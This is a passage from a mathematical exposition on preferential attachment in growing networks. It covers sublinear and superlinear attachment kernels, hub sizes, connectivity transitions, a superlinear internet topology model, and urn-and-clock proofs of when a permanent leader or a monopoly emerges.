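At γ = 1/2 exactly, the second sum is $1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + \dots$, which grows as $\ln k$. It therefore adds a power of $k$, and the result is

$$n_k \sim k^{(\mu^2-1)/2}\,e^{-2\mu\sqrt{k}}.$$

When $\gamma$ is below 1/2, the second sum grows as a power of $k$, so it stays in the exponent as an extra term $\frac{\mu^2}{2}\,k^{1-2\gamma}/(1-2\gamma)$. The third sum also adds a term when $\gamma$ is below 1/3, the fourth when it is below 1/4, and so on.

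The exact product changes smoothly with γ, so the network does not change abruptly at 1/2, 1/3 or 1/4. These values only mark where the approximation needs another term to stay within a constant factor of the exact product. For any γ above zero, the first term dominates at high degree. At γ = 0, the approximation needs every term. Every sum then equals $k$, and since $1 - 1/2 + 1/3 - \dots$ is $\ln 2$, the total is $-k\ln 2$, which again gives $2^{-k}$.

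### How large the largest hub gets

The largest degree in a network of $t$ nodes is roughly the degree that one node is expected to exceed, so $t\,n_{>k} = 1$. With the stretched exponential this becomes $\ln t \approx \mu k^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$, and solving for $k$ gives

$$k_{\max} \approx \left(\frac{1-\gamma}{\mu}\,\ln t\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

The largest hub therefore grows only as a power of the logarithm of the network's size. The approximation is crude at realistic sizes, so the figures below come from the exact product.

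| γ | Nodes with at least 10 links, per million | Nodes with at least 100 links, per million | Largest hub among a million nodes | Largest hub among a billion nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,000 | 0 | 21 | 31 |
| 1/2 | 9,700 | under 0.001 | 50 | 97 |
| 0.9 | 17,700 | 59 | 380 | 2,600 |
| 1 | 18,200 | 198 | 1,400 | 45,000 |

At γ = 1/2, when a network grows a thousandfold, its largest hub only gains about twice as many links as it had before. The hub's share of all links therefore falls by a factor of about 500, compared with about 32 under the linear rule.

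The square-root rule produces about half as many nodes with ten or more links as the linear rule does, but almost none with a hundred or more.

Early arrival is worth less as well. A node that arrived when the network had $t_i$ nodes gains links at a rate of $k^\gamma/(\mu t)$, and if chance plays no part its degree is

$$k = \left(1+\frac{1-\gamma}{\mu}\ln\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

For the 100th node in a network of a million, this gives about 20 links at γ = 1/2, compared with 100 under the linear rule and 10 with no preference (γ = 0). Early nodes are also less likely to be left with only their first link. Krapivsky and colleagues found that the probability of this is $(t_i/t)^{1/\mu}$, which for the 100th node is 1% under the linear rule, 0.1% at γ = 1/2 and 0.01% at γ = 0.

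### Why γ = 0.9 looks like γ = 1

The stretched exponential for γ = 0.9 depends on degree mainly through $k^{0.1}$, and over a thousandfold range of degree $k^{0.1}$ only doubles. On a chart with logarithmic axes, a power law is a straight line with slope −ν, while the curve for γ = 0.9 has a slope of roughly $-(\gamma + \mu k^{1-\gamma})$ and so steepens very gradually. The exact solutions give these average slopes, without the minus sign:

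| Range of degree | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 to 100 | 3.3 | 2.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.1 | 3.0 |

At degree 1,000 the two exact solutions differ by a factor of about 30, so Krapivsky and colleagues slightly understated the effect of γ when they described it as weak up to that degree. But even under the linear rule, only four nodes in a billion have exactly 1,000 links, so few real networks are large enough to show the difference.

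In a network of a million nodes, the evidence has to come from lower degrees. The linear rule predicts 198 nodes with at least a hundred links and γ = 0.9 predicts 59, a difference that would be easy to detect if the kernel were known to be a pure power of $k$. The count is much less informative if the kernel might also include a constant, because the linear kernel $k + 0.55$ also gives 59 such nodes. Its largest hub has about 500 links, compared with 380 for γ = 0.9, but chance could easily produce that gap. Good data could still separate these two kernels by the number of nodes with at least ten links, which is 15,800 for $k + 0.55$ and 17,700 for γ = 0.9. However, real kernels can depart from either form at low degree, which makes this difference unreliable. The same ambiguity let Krapivsky and colleagues match one citation record with both kinds of kernel.

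One way around this is to estimate the kernel without assuming its form. Gao and colleagues divide the number of nodes above degree $k$ by the number at degree $k$. This ratio tends to $A_k/\mu$, and they proved that it recovers the kernel, up to a constant factor, from a single snapshot of a sufficiently large network. Their proof covers networks in which each newcomer brings one link and the kernel is linear or, in most cases, sublinear. At degree 100 the ratio should be 50 for γ = 1 and 35 for γ = 0.9. But a million-node network has only about four nodes with exactly 100 links if γ = 1, and about two if γ = 0.9, so the estimate is very noisy at the high degrees where the kernels diverge.

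The growth of the largest hub doesn't help much either. For γ = 0.9 the formula $(\ln t)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$ is the tenth power of a logarithm, which grows 58-fold between a million and a billion nodes, while the exact product grows only about sevenfold. They differ because the formula drops the 1 inside the bracket of the growth law above, and for the oldest nodes $0.1\ln t/\mu$ exceeds that 1 only beyond about 66 million nodes. In smaller networks the largest hub still grows much like a power of $t$, as it does under the linear rule.

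### What mathematicians later proved

The rate-equation argument assumes that the total weight of all nodes is approximately $\mu t$ for large $t$. This holds automatically for the linear rule, but for other rules the total is random and depends on the network's whole history, so the assumption needs a proof.

In *Random tree growth with general weight function* (2004), Rudas proved that for a wide class of kernels the degree distribution falls as $\exp(-c\sum_j 1/A_j)$, where $c$ is a computable constant. For $k^\gamma$ the sum is the same $k^{1-\gamma}/(1-\gamma)$ as before. In *Random Trees and General Branching Processes* (2007), Rudas, Tóth and Valkó proved the full product formula, showing that the fraction of nodes with each degree converges with probability one, not merely on average, to the value the formula gives.

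Their method avoids the sum of the rates over all nodes by giving each node its own clock. A node of degree $k$ gains its next link at rate $A_k$, whatever the other nodes do. The next link in the network then goes to a given node with probability equal to its rate divided by the sum of all the rates, which is the original rule. The number of nodes grows exponentially, at a rate that solves the same equation as μ. The ages of the nodes therefore follow an exponential distribution with rate μ, much as the ages of genera did in Yule's model. The factor $A_j/(\mu+A_j)$ is the chance that a node that reaches degree $j$ gains another link by the time the network is observed.

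Rudas and colleagues also described what the network looks like from a randomly chosen node. The nodes that linked to it are its children, the nodes that linked to those are its grandchildren, and so on. The fraction of nodes with any particular finite family tree below them also converges. For example, by their formula, the fraction with exactly one child and no grandchildren is 1/6 for γ = 0, about 15% for γ = 1/2 and 2/15 for γ = 1. In the limit, a typical node also has an endless line of ancestors, each with a finite family of its own. The average size of these families is infinite, because the expected number of descendants in every generation is exactly one.

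Dereich and Mörters (2008), in *Random networks with sublinear preferential attachment*, proved that the degree distribution still has a stretched exponential tail when newcomers bring a varying number of links instead of one each. In their model, a newcomer links independently to each existing node, with a probability equal to the kernel divided by the number of nodes. They also proved that any given node's degree eventually grows as $(\ln t)^{1/(1-\gamma)}$, the same rate as the largest hub.

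For γ below 1/2, they also calculated the hub's lead. At γ = 1/3, an old node has about $(\tfrac23\ln t)^{3/2}$ links and the hub has about $\ln t$ more. For a million nodes, that is roughly 28 links for the old node and 14 more for the hub. A permanent leader emerges only when γ is above 1/2; otherwise, later arrivals keep taking the lead. Banerjee and Bhamidi (2020) derived the size and arrival time of the changing hub when each newcomer brings exactly one link, in *Persistence of hubs in growing random networks*.

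### Two types of node, 2026

*Sublinear Multi-Type Preferential Attachment* (Ben-Hamou, Broutin and Cazaux, November 2026) extended the limit theorem to networks with two types of node, A and B. Each new node is of type A with a fixed probability $p$. It then links to its own type or the other one, with probabilities that can depend on its type. Within the chosen type, each node's chance of receiving the link is proportional to $k^\gamma$. The theorem also covers a variant that skips the choice of type and instead multiplies each existing node's weight by a factor for the new node's preference between types.

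Ben-Hamou and colleagues proved that if γ is below some positive threshold $\gamma_0$, the fraction of nodes with each combination of type and degree converges with probability one to a fixed limit. The threshold depends on the other probabilities and may be small. When the two types are equally common and equally inclined to link across, the proof works for γ below 1/7. Earlier work had settled γ = 0 and γ = 1. They conjecture that convergence holds for every γ from 0 to 1, but it is still unproven for cases such as a two-type network with the square-root rule.

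In the version where newcomers pick a type first, the limit for type A is the one-type formula with a different constant:

$$n_{k,A} = p\,\frac{c_A}{k^{\gamma}}\prod_{j=1}^{k}\frac{1}{1+c_A/j^{\gamma}}.$$

The constant $c_A$ replaces μ. The products must now sum to the average number of incoming links per type-A node, which need not be one. If newcomers favour type A, $c_A$ is smaller and type A has larger hubs. But its tail is still a stretched exponential with $k^{1-\gamma}$ in the exponent. Only γ = 1 gives a power law, so favouring one group can't restore the very large hubs of the linear rule.

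The older proof does not carry over because a node's chance now depends on the total weight of its own type. The ratio between the two totals can change, so the nodes' clocks no longer run independently. Ben-Hamou and colleagues instead compared the growing network with a deterministic equation for the fractions of nodes, and showed that the equation has exactly one equilibrium. To show that the fractions approach it, they ran two linked copies of a random process, starting one at the equilibrium. When γ is small enough, the copies meet faster than they separate. For larger γ, the argument still lacks a proof that the equation has a solution from every starting point and always leads to the equilibrium.

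## 2000 to 2008: superlinear rules and the node that takes almost every link

A network with γ above one cannot keep up the steady growth of the linear and sublinear cases. If it did, its total weight would stay at $\mu t$, and a node that arrived when the network had $t_i$ nodes would, leaving out chance, have degree

$$k = \left(1-\frac{\gamma-1}{\mu}\ln\frac{t}{t_i}\right)^{-1/(\gamma-1)}.$$

This is the sublinear growth law, rewritten for γ above one. The bracket now shrinks as the network grows and reaches zero at $t = t_i\,e^{\mu/(\gamma-1)}$, where the degree would be infinite. Steady growth has to end before then. With μ = 2, its lowest possible value when γ is above one, the first node reaches this point at about 55 nodes for γ = 1.5, at 22,000 for γ = 1.2 and at $2\times10^{17}$ for γ = 1.05. These sizes are rough, because μ rises along the way and chance can make a node grow faster,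 but the timing clearly depends strongly on γ.

Krapivsky and colleagues worked out in 2000 what replaces steady growth.

### Solving the rate equation above γ = 1

The first step is to find how fast the total weight $W$ grows. No node can have more than $t$ links, so a node with $k$ links has weight at most $t^{\gamma-1}k$. The degrees add up to $2t$, so $W$ is at most $2t^\gamma$.

Krapivsky and colleagues derived the lower limit from the chance that one node has received every link so far. This chance is a product of factors $j^\gamma/W(j)$, one for each size $j$ the network has passed through. If $W$ grew more slowly than $t^\gamma$, the product would eventually exceed one, which a probability cannot do. So $W$ grows as $t^\gamma$, just as it would if a single node had a fixed share of the links.

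Putting $W = t^\gamma$ into the rate equation makes it possible to solve for one degree at a time. The number of nodes with one link obeys

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = 1-\frac{N_1}{t^\gamma}.$$

Since $N_1$ cannot be much larger than $t$, the last term shrinks at least as fast as $t^{1-\gamma}$ and soon stops mattering. This leaves $N_1 \approx t$, so almost every node keeps the single link it arrived with. For the next two degrees,

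$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} \approx \frac{N_1}{t^\gamma} = t^{1-\gamma}, \qquad N_2 \approx \frac{t^{2-\gamma}}{2-\gamma},$$

$$\frac{dN_3}{dt} \approx \frac{2^\gamma N_2}{t^\gamma}, \qquad N_3 \approx \frac{2^\gamma\,t^{3-2\gamma}}{(2-\gamma)(3-2\gamma)}.$$

The pattern continues as

$$N_k \approx J_k\,t^{\,k-(k-1)\gamma}, \qquad J_k = \prod_{j=1}^{k-1}\frac{j^\gamma}{1-j(\gamma-1)}.$$

The power of $t$ follows from an ordinary node's chance of getting the next link, which is of order $t^{-\gamma}$. Over $t$ steps this adds up to $t^{1-\gamma}$, which is roughly the fraction of nodes that ever gain an extra link. Each further link multiplies that fraction by another $t^{1-\gamma}$, and a node with $k$ links has gained $k-1$ extra links.

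The network has $2t$ link ends, and the nodes with one link hold about $t$ of them. Nodes with two, three or four links are too rare to hold a sizeable share, so very few nodes must hold the other $t$. Two nodes could not share these ends for long. If γ = 1.5 and they hold 60% and 40% of them, the larger node gets about 65% of the new links that go to either, and its lead keeps growing. Eventually one node, the hub, has nearly $t$ links and a weight of nearly $t^\gamma$, which matches the total weight assumed at the start.

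### The connectivity transitions

The formula for $N_k$ describes growth only while its power of $t$ is positive, which requires

$$k < \frac{\gamma}{\gamma-1}.$$

The number of nodes above that degree stops increasing, however large the network becomes. As γ falls towards one, the node counts at more and more degrees switch from levelling off to growing with the network. Krapivsky and colleagues called these changes connectivity transitions.

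| γ | Degrees whose number of nodes keeps growing | How the rarest of these grows |
|---|---|---|
| above 2 | 1 | $t$ |
| 3/2 to 2 | 1 and 2 | $t^{2-\gamma}$ |
| 4/3 to 3/2 | 1 to 3 | $t^{3-2\gamma}$ |
| 5/4 to 4/3 | 1 to 4 | $t^{4-3\gamma}$ |
| $(m+1)/m$ to $m/(m-1)$ | 1 to $m$ | $t^{m-(m-1)\gamma}$ |

Infinitely many transitions occur, and they get closer together as γ falls toward 1. Exactly at a transition, the number of nodes with the borderline degree grows as the logarithm of $t$.

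The hub's share of the links tends to 1 in every row of the table. Barabási's textbook *Network Science* says that for γ above 2 almost all nodes connect to "a few super-hubs", and that γ between 1 and 2 gives a similar but less extreme result. If each new node brings one link, however, there is exactly one such hub in the limit for any γ above 1. Several appear only if each new node brings several links.

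The derivation above is not rigorous, but Oliveira and Spencer (2005), in *Connectivity transitions in networks with super-linear preferential attachment*, proved that the transitions exist. Sethuraman and Venkataramani (2017), in *On the growth of a superlinear preferential attachment scheme*, proved the growth formulas. As a result, two networks grown separately by the same superlinear rule end up with almost the same shape. *On the largest common subtree of uniform attachment trees* (2026) showed that the largest structure they share contains nearly all of their nodes.

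### γ = 1.2: four degrees that grow and one on the border

For γ = 1.2, the limit $\gamma/(\gamma-1)$ is 6. The numbers of nodes with two, three, four and five links grow as $t^{0.8}$, $t^{0.6}$, $t^{0.4}$ and $t^{0.2}$, so when the network grows a thousandfold, they increase by factors of about 250, 63, 16 and 4. The number of nodes with six links, exactly at the limit, grows only logarithmically. The number with seven or more links stops growing.

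These powers describe a network of a million nodes poorly, because the coefficients $J_k$ rise steeply, from 1.25 for degree 2 to 4.8, 45 and 1,180 for degrees 3, 4 and 5. At a million nodes the formulas predict 79,000 nodes with two links, 19,000 with three, 11,000 with four and 19,000 with five. There is no good reason to expect more nodes with five links than with four. The formulas for four and five links give equal counts at about 13 million nodes, and the expected ordering becomes clear only well beyond that size. The estimate for degree 2 is much better because its corrections are smaller.

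### γ = 3: a node that never misses a link

When γ is above 2, the first node has a positive chance of receiving every link for ever. Krapivsky and Redner (2023), in *The Magic of Networks Grown by Redirection*, call a node that all others link to a "bible". If the first node has all $N$ links so far, the formula for a star gives it a chance of $1/(1+N^{1-\gamma})$ of getting the next one. The chance that it never misses is the product of these probabilities:

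$$P = \prod_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1+N^{1-\gamma}}.$$

For γ = 3 the product has a closed form,

$$P = \prod_{N=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{1+1/N^2} = \frac{\pi}{\sinh\pi} \approx 0.27.$$

Most of the risk that the first node misses a link comes at the beginning. The first factor is 1/2, because the first two nodes start with one link each, and the next three are 0.80, 0.90 and 0.94. If the first node reaches ten links without missing one, it has a 90% chance of taking all the later ones.

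The second node has the same 27% chance, so the network stays a perfect star forever in about 54% of runs. In the remaining runs, a few links go elsewhere early on, but one node still takes all but a finite number of the rest. Krapivsky and Krioukov simulated three networks with γ = 3, one link per newcomer and 100,000 nodes, and reported that all three were stars. The probability of this is about 16% if each network starts from a single link, so either they had some luck or the starting network already favoured one node.

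The chance drops quickly as γ decreases. It is 11% for γ = 2.5 and zero for γ = 2, where the factors are $N/(N+1)$ and their product after $N$ links is $1/(N+1)$. After a million links, the first node then has a one-in-a-million chance of having received every link. Missing some links barely affects the outcome, though, because at γ = 2 the hub misses only ten or twenty in a million.

### The largest hub among a million nodes

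Under a superlinear rule, the largest degree eventually grows in proportion to $t$. If γ is well above one, the hub in a network of a million nodes already has hundreds of times as many links as it would under the linear rule.

| γ | Largest hub among a million nodes | Share of all links that involve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 50 | 0.005% |
| 1 | 1,400 | 0.14% |
| 1.2 | about 900,000 | about 90% |
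| 1.5 | 998,000 | 99.8% |
| 3 | all but a few links | almost 100% |

For γ above one, the easiest way to find the hub's size is to count the links that go to other nodes. Nearly every such link goes to a node with one link and gives it a second, so the count is close to $N_2$, the number of nodes with two links. For γ = 1.5, the leading term in the expansion is 2,000 and the next adds about 80. For γ = 1.2, the leading term is 79,000 and the next adds 14,000, with smaller corrections after that.

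The hub's size varies little between runs once γ is well above one. For γ = 1.5 and a million nodes, a limit theorem by Sethuraman and Venkataramani gives a standard deviation of about 45 links. Luck in the early draws decides which node becomes the hub. Under the linear rule, early luck also strongly affects how big the largest hub gets.

Condensation can also come from differences in intrinsic quality, even when preference is linear. In *Bose-Einstein condensation in complex networks*, Bianconi and Barabási multiplied each node's degree by a fixed quality and found that, for some distributions of quality, the best node takes a fixed share of all links.

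The star also depends on newcomers linking to exactly the node they choose. In *Preferential Attachment with Local Flexibility* (2025), a newcomer picks a target by the usual rule but may attach to a nearby node instead. Superlinear preference then produces a layered hierarchy, and the degree distribution keeps changing as the network grows.

### When a million nodes is too few

The results so far describe very large networks, and how large is large enough depends on γ. For γ = 1.05, the formula $N_2 \approx t^{2-\gamma}/(2-\gamma)$ gives

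$$N_2 \approx \frac{(10^6)^{0.95}}{0.95} \approx 528{,}000.$$

In a network of a million nodes, more than half would have two links. But the derivation holds only if nearly all nodes have one, so the formula cannot apply yet. Such a network is in its preasymptotic regime, the range of sizes over which it does not yet show its long-run behaviour.

Suppose a star of a million nodes grows with γ = 1.05. The hub's weight would be $(10^6)^{1.05}$, or about two million, and the outer nodes would have a combined weight of one million. The hub would get the next link only about two times out of three, even though every existing link is attached to it.

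| γ | Share of nodes with two links at a million nodes, by the formula | Hub's chance of the next link in a perfect star of a million | Size at which the formula gives 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 53% | 67% | $3\times10^{40}$ |
| 1.15 | 15% | 89% | $6\times10^{13}$ |
| 1.2 | 8% | 94% | $3\times10^{10}$ |
| 1.5 | 0.2% | 99.9% | 40,000 |

The share falls as $t^{-(\gamma-1)}$, which is why the sizes in the last column are so large. At γ = 1.05, the network has to grow about a millionfold for the share to halve.

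Simulations show the same gradual change. *Efficient Network Generation Under General Preferential Attachment* (2014) reports on 100 networks of a million nodes for each of several exponents, using a model with directed links and a constant in the kernel. As the exponent rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the largest node's share of the links went from the level typical of a power-law network to that of a star. The paper calls this a phase transition, but in an infinite network the change would happen exactly at γ = 1. The estimate at the start of this section, $t = e^{2/(\gamma-1)}$, gives a changeover near γ = 1.15 for a million nodes, and closer to 1 for larger networks.

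### The internet model that should not have worked

*Accurately modeling the Internet topology* (Zhou and Mondragón, 2004) proposed a superlinear growth model for the internet. Its nodes are autonomous systems, networks under a single management, such as an internet provider's network. A map from April 2002 has 11,122 nodes and 30,054 links. Its degree distribution looks like a power law with exponent ν ≈ 2.22. The best-connected node has 2,839 links, so it links directly to about a quarter of the others.

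Linear models had trouble with that node. The Barabási–Albert model gives a largest degree of only 292 in a network of the same size. Zhou and Mondragón had an earlier model, called interactive growth, in which old nodes also form new links with each other when a newcomer arrives. With a linear kernel it reached 700. They then replaced the kernel with

$$A_k = k^{\,1+0.048\log_{10}k}.$$

The exponent is 1.05 for a node with ten links, 1.10 for one with a hundred and about 1.17 for the largest hub. They chose this form because earlier measurements suggested that small nodes gain links at a roughly linear rate and large ones at a superlinear rate. (*Understanding the internet topology evolution dynamics* gives the same kernel with a coefficient of 0.021 because it uses natural logarithms.) They also changed the growth steps so that each new node links to one or two existing nodes, called hosts,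 and one of the hosts forms one or two further links to other old nodes.

| | Internet map, 2002 | Superlinear model | Interactive growth, linear | Barabási–Albert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest degree | 2,839 | 2,785 | 700 | 292 |
| Tail exponent ν | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 3 |
| Links among the top 1% of nodes, as a share of those possible | 27% | 30% | 32% | 4.5% |

The linear interactive model already matches the tail exponent and nearly matches the links among the top nodes. The main evidence for a superlinear kernel is therefore that it better reproduces the largest hub, though it also better reproduces other features, such as the number of short loops. Zhou and Mondragón fitted the kernel to the largest degree, so its match to that degree is not an independent test.

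They also tried a plain power, $k^{1.15}$, with the original interactive growth steps. This gave the right largest degree but too many links among the top nodes. The top 1% of nodes had 42% of the possible links between them.

The superlinear model reproduces a power law at the internet's size, yet no superlinear rule has a power law as its limit. Krapivsky and Krioukov took up this paradox in 2008. They suspected at first that the extra links per newcomer might restore the power law, so they began by working out the limit for that case.

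### Two links per newcomer

If each newcomer links to two different nodes, the limit has two hubs. Almost every other node links to both, so neither hub can get far ahead of the other. Krapivsky and Krioukov called this structure an open book. The link between the two hubs is the spine, and each remaining node forms a triangular page with it. With $m$ links per newcomer, there are $m$ hubs, and nearly all other nodes have degree $m$.

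So extra links do not restore the power law. The transitions also occur at the same values of γ as before, but every degree in the pattern moves up by $m-1$. With two links per newcomer, nodes with three links take the place of those with two, and their number is

$$N_3 \approx \frac{3\cdot2^{\gamma-1}}{2-\gamma}\,t^{2-\gamma}.$$

This is $3\cdot2^{\gamma-1}$ times the value of $N_2$ in the one-link case, or about 3.3 times for γ = 1.15. Part of the increase comes from the weight of ordinary nodes, which is now $2^\gamma$ instead of 1. Each newcomer also makes two draws, and both must select a hub. The first draw can select either hub, but the second can select only the other one, because a newcomer cannot link to the same node twice.

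For γ = 1.15 and two links per newcomer, the formula gives nodes with three links a share of 98% at 10,000 nodes, roughly the internet's size at the time. As with γ = 1.05 above, this shows only that the network is far from its limit. The share is still 12% at ten billion nodes and falls to 1% only at about $10^{17}$ nodes. Krapivsky and Krioukov calculated that with one link per newcomer, the share falls to about 1% at $10^8$ nodes.

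They took the gap between $10^8$ and $10^{17}$ as a sign of how much the second link matters, but the comparison is uneven. A node with three links has gained two since joining in the one-link network, but only one in the two-link network. The fair comparison is with nodes that have two links in the one-link network, whose share falls to 1% at $6\times10^{13}$. The second link therefore delays the limit by a factor of about 3,000 in network size, which is still large but much less than a billion.

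### What the simulations found

Krapivsky and Krioukov also simulated networks of 100 to 100,000 nodes, with six values of γ from 1.15 to 3 and one, two, three or six links per new node. They generated up to 100 networks for the smaller sizes.

With one link per newcomer and γ = 1.15, the share of nodes with three links stayed constant over the whole range of sizes, as it would under the linear rule, but it fell for the higher values of γ. With two links per newcomer, the share was constant for γ = 1.23 as well. The full degree distributions are consistent with this, since they were straighter on logarithmic axes and changed less with size when each newcomer brought more links.

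When γ is slightly above one, a network's degree distribution first comes close to the linear rule's power law and departs from it only much later. This explains how a superlinear model can match the internet's degree distribution. A power law therefore does not rule out a superlinear kernel, even if it persists while a network grows from 100 nodes to 100,000.

But the size of $10^{17}$ applies to the plain exponent of 1.15, which Zhou and Mondragón used only in the variant they rejected. In their final kernel, the exponent keeps rising with degree and would be 1.48 for a hub with ten billion links. If a two-hub network of that size grew by the final kernel, only about one newcomer in 20,000 would miss at least one hub, compared with one in ten for $k^{1.15}$. The final kernel therefore approaches its limit at a much smaller size than Krapivsky and Krioukov's estimate suggests. By the same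 calculation, more than a third of newcomers would miss at least one hub at 11,122 nodes, so Krapivsky and Krioukov's explanation still holds for the internet of 2002.

A long preasymptotic regime explains the power law but not why the model also reproduces other features of the internet, such as the distances between nodes. Krapivsky and Krioukov traced this success to the dense links among the top nodes. A model that reproduces those links has limited freedom in how it connects nodes of different degree. They calculated that, for nodes of medium degree, this constraint narrows the possible range of their neighbours' average degree by up to 80%. Earlier work had found that most of the internet's other features follow from which degrees connect to which, apart from how often a node's neighbours link to each other.

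They suggested that other networks with power-law tails may also be slowly moving toward a few dominant hubs, particularly since the average number of links per node rises in some networks as they grow. They also asked whether the same could apply to wealth, whose upper tail roughly follows a power law, and whether a shrinking middle class might be an early sign. They did not test this with data.

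## 1990 to 2026: proofs of where the thresholds lie

Rate equations track expected numbers, which can hide what happens in a single run. If two holders have equal shares on average, they may be nearly equal in every run, or each may take everything in half of the runs. Most proofs that settle such questions replace the random draws with random clocks. Burgess Davis published this method in 1990, in a paper on random walks that favour paths they have already taken, and credited it to Herman Rubin. Athreya (2007), in *Preferential Attachment Random Graphs with General Weight Function*, mentions using a similar construction earlier, for the linear urn in a PhD thesis in the 1960s.

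### Clocks in place of draws

Each holder has its own clock, which runs independently of the others. Once a holder has $k$ units, its clock rings after an exponentially distributed random time with mean $1/k^\gamma$. The holder then gains a unit, and the mean time to the next ring becomes $1/(k+1)^\gamma$.

Exponential waits are memoryless, so a clock that has run for a while is no closer to ringing than one that has just started. When several such clocks run at once, each clock's chance of ringing next is proportional to its rate, which is one divided by its mean wait. Here the rate is $k^\gamma$, so the chances match the attachment rule exactly, and the order of the rings, ignoring their times, gives the urn with feedback. The advantage is that the holders are now independent, and each holder's history is a sum of independent waits.

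The behaviour of that sum depends on γ. For a holder that starts with one unit:

| γ | Mean time to reach 1,000 units | Mean time to reach a million | Variance of the time to 1,000 | Variance of the time to a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 62 | 1,999 | 7.5 | 14.4 |
| 3/4 | 19 | 123 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 7.5 | 14.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 1.64 | 1.64 | 1.08 | 1.08 |

When γ = 2, the mean waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, and their sum never exceeds about 1.64. The clock therefore rings infinitely often in a finite time. Probabilists call this explosion, and it happens for every γ above 1.

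Suppose one holder's clock explodes at time 1.3 and its rival's would explode at time 1.9. By time 1.3, the first holder has gained infinitely many units and the rival only finitely many. Any later ring of the rival's clock would come after infinitely many other rings, so it never happens in the urn. The two explosion times are never exactly equal, because both have continuous distributions. So from some point on, one holder gets every unit, an outcome called monopoly.

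When γ is 1 or less, no clock explodes, and the question becomes which holder reaches each size first. Let $X_j$ and $X'_j$ be the waits of two holders at size $j$. From the moment that both have passed some size $m$, the gap between their arrival times at size $k$ changes by

$$\sum_{j=m}^{k-1}(X_j-X'_j).$$

Each term has mean zero and variance $2/j^{2\gamma}$. If γ is above 1/2, these variances have a finite sum, so the series converges by a theorem of Kolmogorov's. The gap settles at a nonzero value, so one holder reaches every large size before the other and keeps the lead permanently. If γ is 1/2 or less, the variance of the sum grows without limit and the gap keeps changing sign.

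### Three regimes for a fixed set of holders

These arguments prove a theorem about any finite number of holders with any positive starting amounts. Oliveira gives it for a general kernel $A_k$, with three cases:

- If $\sum 1/A_k$ is finite, monopoly occurs with probability one.
- If $\sum 1/A_k$ is infinite but $\sum 1/A_k^2$ is finite, monopoly has probability zero, but there is a permanent leader with probability one.
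- If $\sum 1/A_k^2$ is infinite, there is no permanent leader.

For $A_k = k^\gamma$, the three cases are $\gamma > 1$, $1/2 < \gamma \le 1$, and $\gamma \le 1/2$. Khanin and Khanin first proved this for powers, in a model of how one outgrowth of a growing nerve cell becomes the axon. Oliveira's version requires the weights to stay above some positive constant. Iyer's *Fixation of leadership in non-Markovian growth processes* (2024) removed that condition and also allowed the weights to be random.

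Drinea, Frieze and Mitzenmacher, who had competing products in mind, had independently proved that the shares become equal in the limit when γ is below 1, and that there is a single winner when γ is above 1. At γ = 1 the split is random, and the process is the urn that George Pólya studied. So when γ is between 1/2 and 1, there is a permanent leader, but its share tends to the same limit as everyone else's.

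A share that tends to 1 is also a weaker outcome than monopoly. When the kernel is a power of $k$, the two occur together, but under the kernel $k\ln(k+1)$ the sum of the mean waits is infinite, so every holder keeps gaining units forever. The clocks still imply that the leader's share tends to 1, because each rival's total grows only as the leader's total raised to some power below one.

Iyer's main theorem also covers clocks whose waits are not exponential, in which case the order of the rings no longer follows an attachment kernel. A leader then emerges with probability one if $\sum(X_j - X'_j)$ converges, and with probability zero otherwise. If each wait is $1/k^\gamma$ times a random factor with finite variance, the thresholds stay at 1/2 for a permanent leader and 1 for monopoly. If the factor has a finite mean but its chance of exceeding $x$ falls only as $x^{-1.5}$, the condition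 raises the first threshold to 2/3 and leaves the second at 1.

### Two holders with 60 and 40 units

For two holders and a power kernel, the chance of getting the next unit depends only on the present share $x$:

$$\frac{x^\gamma}{x^\gamma+(1-x)^\gamma}.$$

The share tends to fall if this chance is below $x$ and rise if it is above $x$. Economists know this kind of model from the theory of increasing returns, in which a product becomes more attractive as more people adopt it. W. Brian Arthur, Yuri Ermoliev and Yuri Kaniovski worked out in the 1980s where the shares in such urns can settle. In Arthur's theory, past choices of technology can lock in a lasting outcome, according to *Large deviations for Generalized Polya Urns with non-binary increments* (2025).

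With 60 and 40 units, the larger holder gets the next unit with probability 55%, 60% or 69% for γ = 1/2, 1 and 2. The clocks also give the long-run outcomes:

| γ | Larger holder's chance of the next unit | Its share at a million units, leaving out chance | Chance that the smaller holder leads in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 55% | 50.1% | no final leader |
| 3/4 | 58% | 51% | 8% |
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 2% |
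| 2 | 69% | 99.99% | 0.025% |

At γ = 3/4, the lead grows from 20 units to about 20,000, even though the leader's share falls from 60% to 51%. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (2025) shows that below γ = 1, the distance from an equal split shrinks as the total to the power −(1 − γ). At γ = 3/4 the exponent is −1/4, so the total has to grow 16-fold for the imbalance to halve. A market with sublinear feedback can therefore look lopsided for a long time.

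At γ = 1 the expected share stays at 60%, but 95% of runs end between about 50% and 69%. If the two holders differ even slightly in ability, with weights of $1.01k$ and $k$, the abler one's share tends to 1. The convergence is extremely slow, because the other holder's total still grows as roughly the 0.99th power of the abler one's.

At γ = 2 the smaller holder typically stops growing at about 120 units. The equal split attracts the shares when γ is below 1, but here it is the boundary between runs that one holder wins and runs that the other wins.

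The smaller holder's chance of winning depends on the starting total as well as the split. With 6 and 4 units instead of 60 and 40, the smaller holder wins about one run in eight at γ = 2, and one in four at γ = 1. Oliveira and Spencer proved in *Avoiding defeat in a balls-in-bins process with feedback* that, for any γ above 1/2 and any fixed unequal split, this chance falls exponentially as the starting total grows. At γ = 2 and a 60/40 split, each additional hundred starting units divides it by several hundred.

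### Head starts, late reversals and the loser's total

When two holders are almost level, a lead must be of the order of the square root of their holdings to make much difference to who ends up ahead. Suppose each has about 10,000 units. By Oliveira's limit theorem, a holder has an 84% chance of ending up ahead if it leads by about 320 units at γ = 0.6, 140 at γ = 1 or 80 at γ = 2. In each case, its chance of never falling behind is 68%. Weaker feedback requires a larger lead because the waits between later gains still add a lot of random variation.

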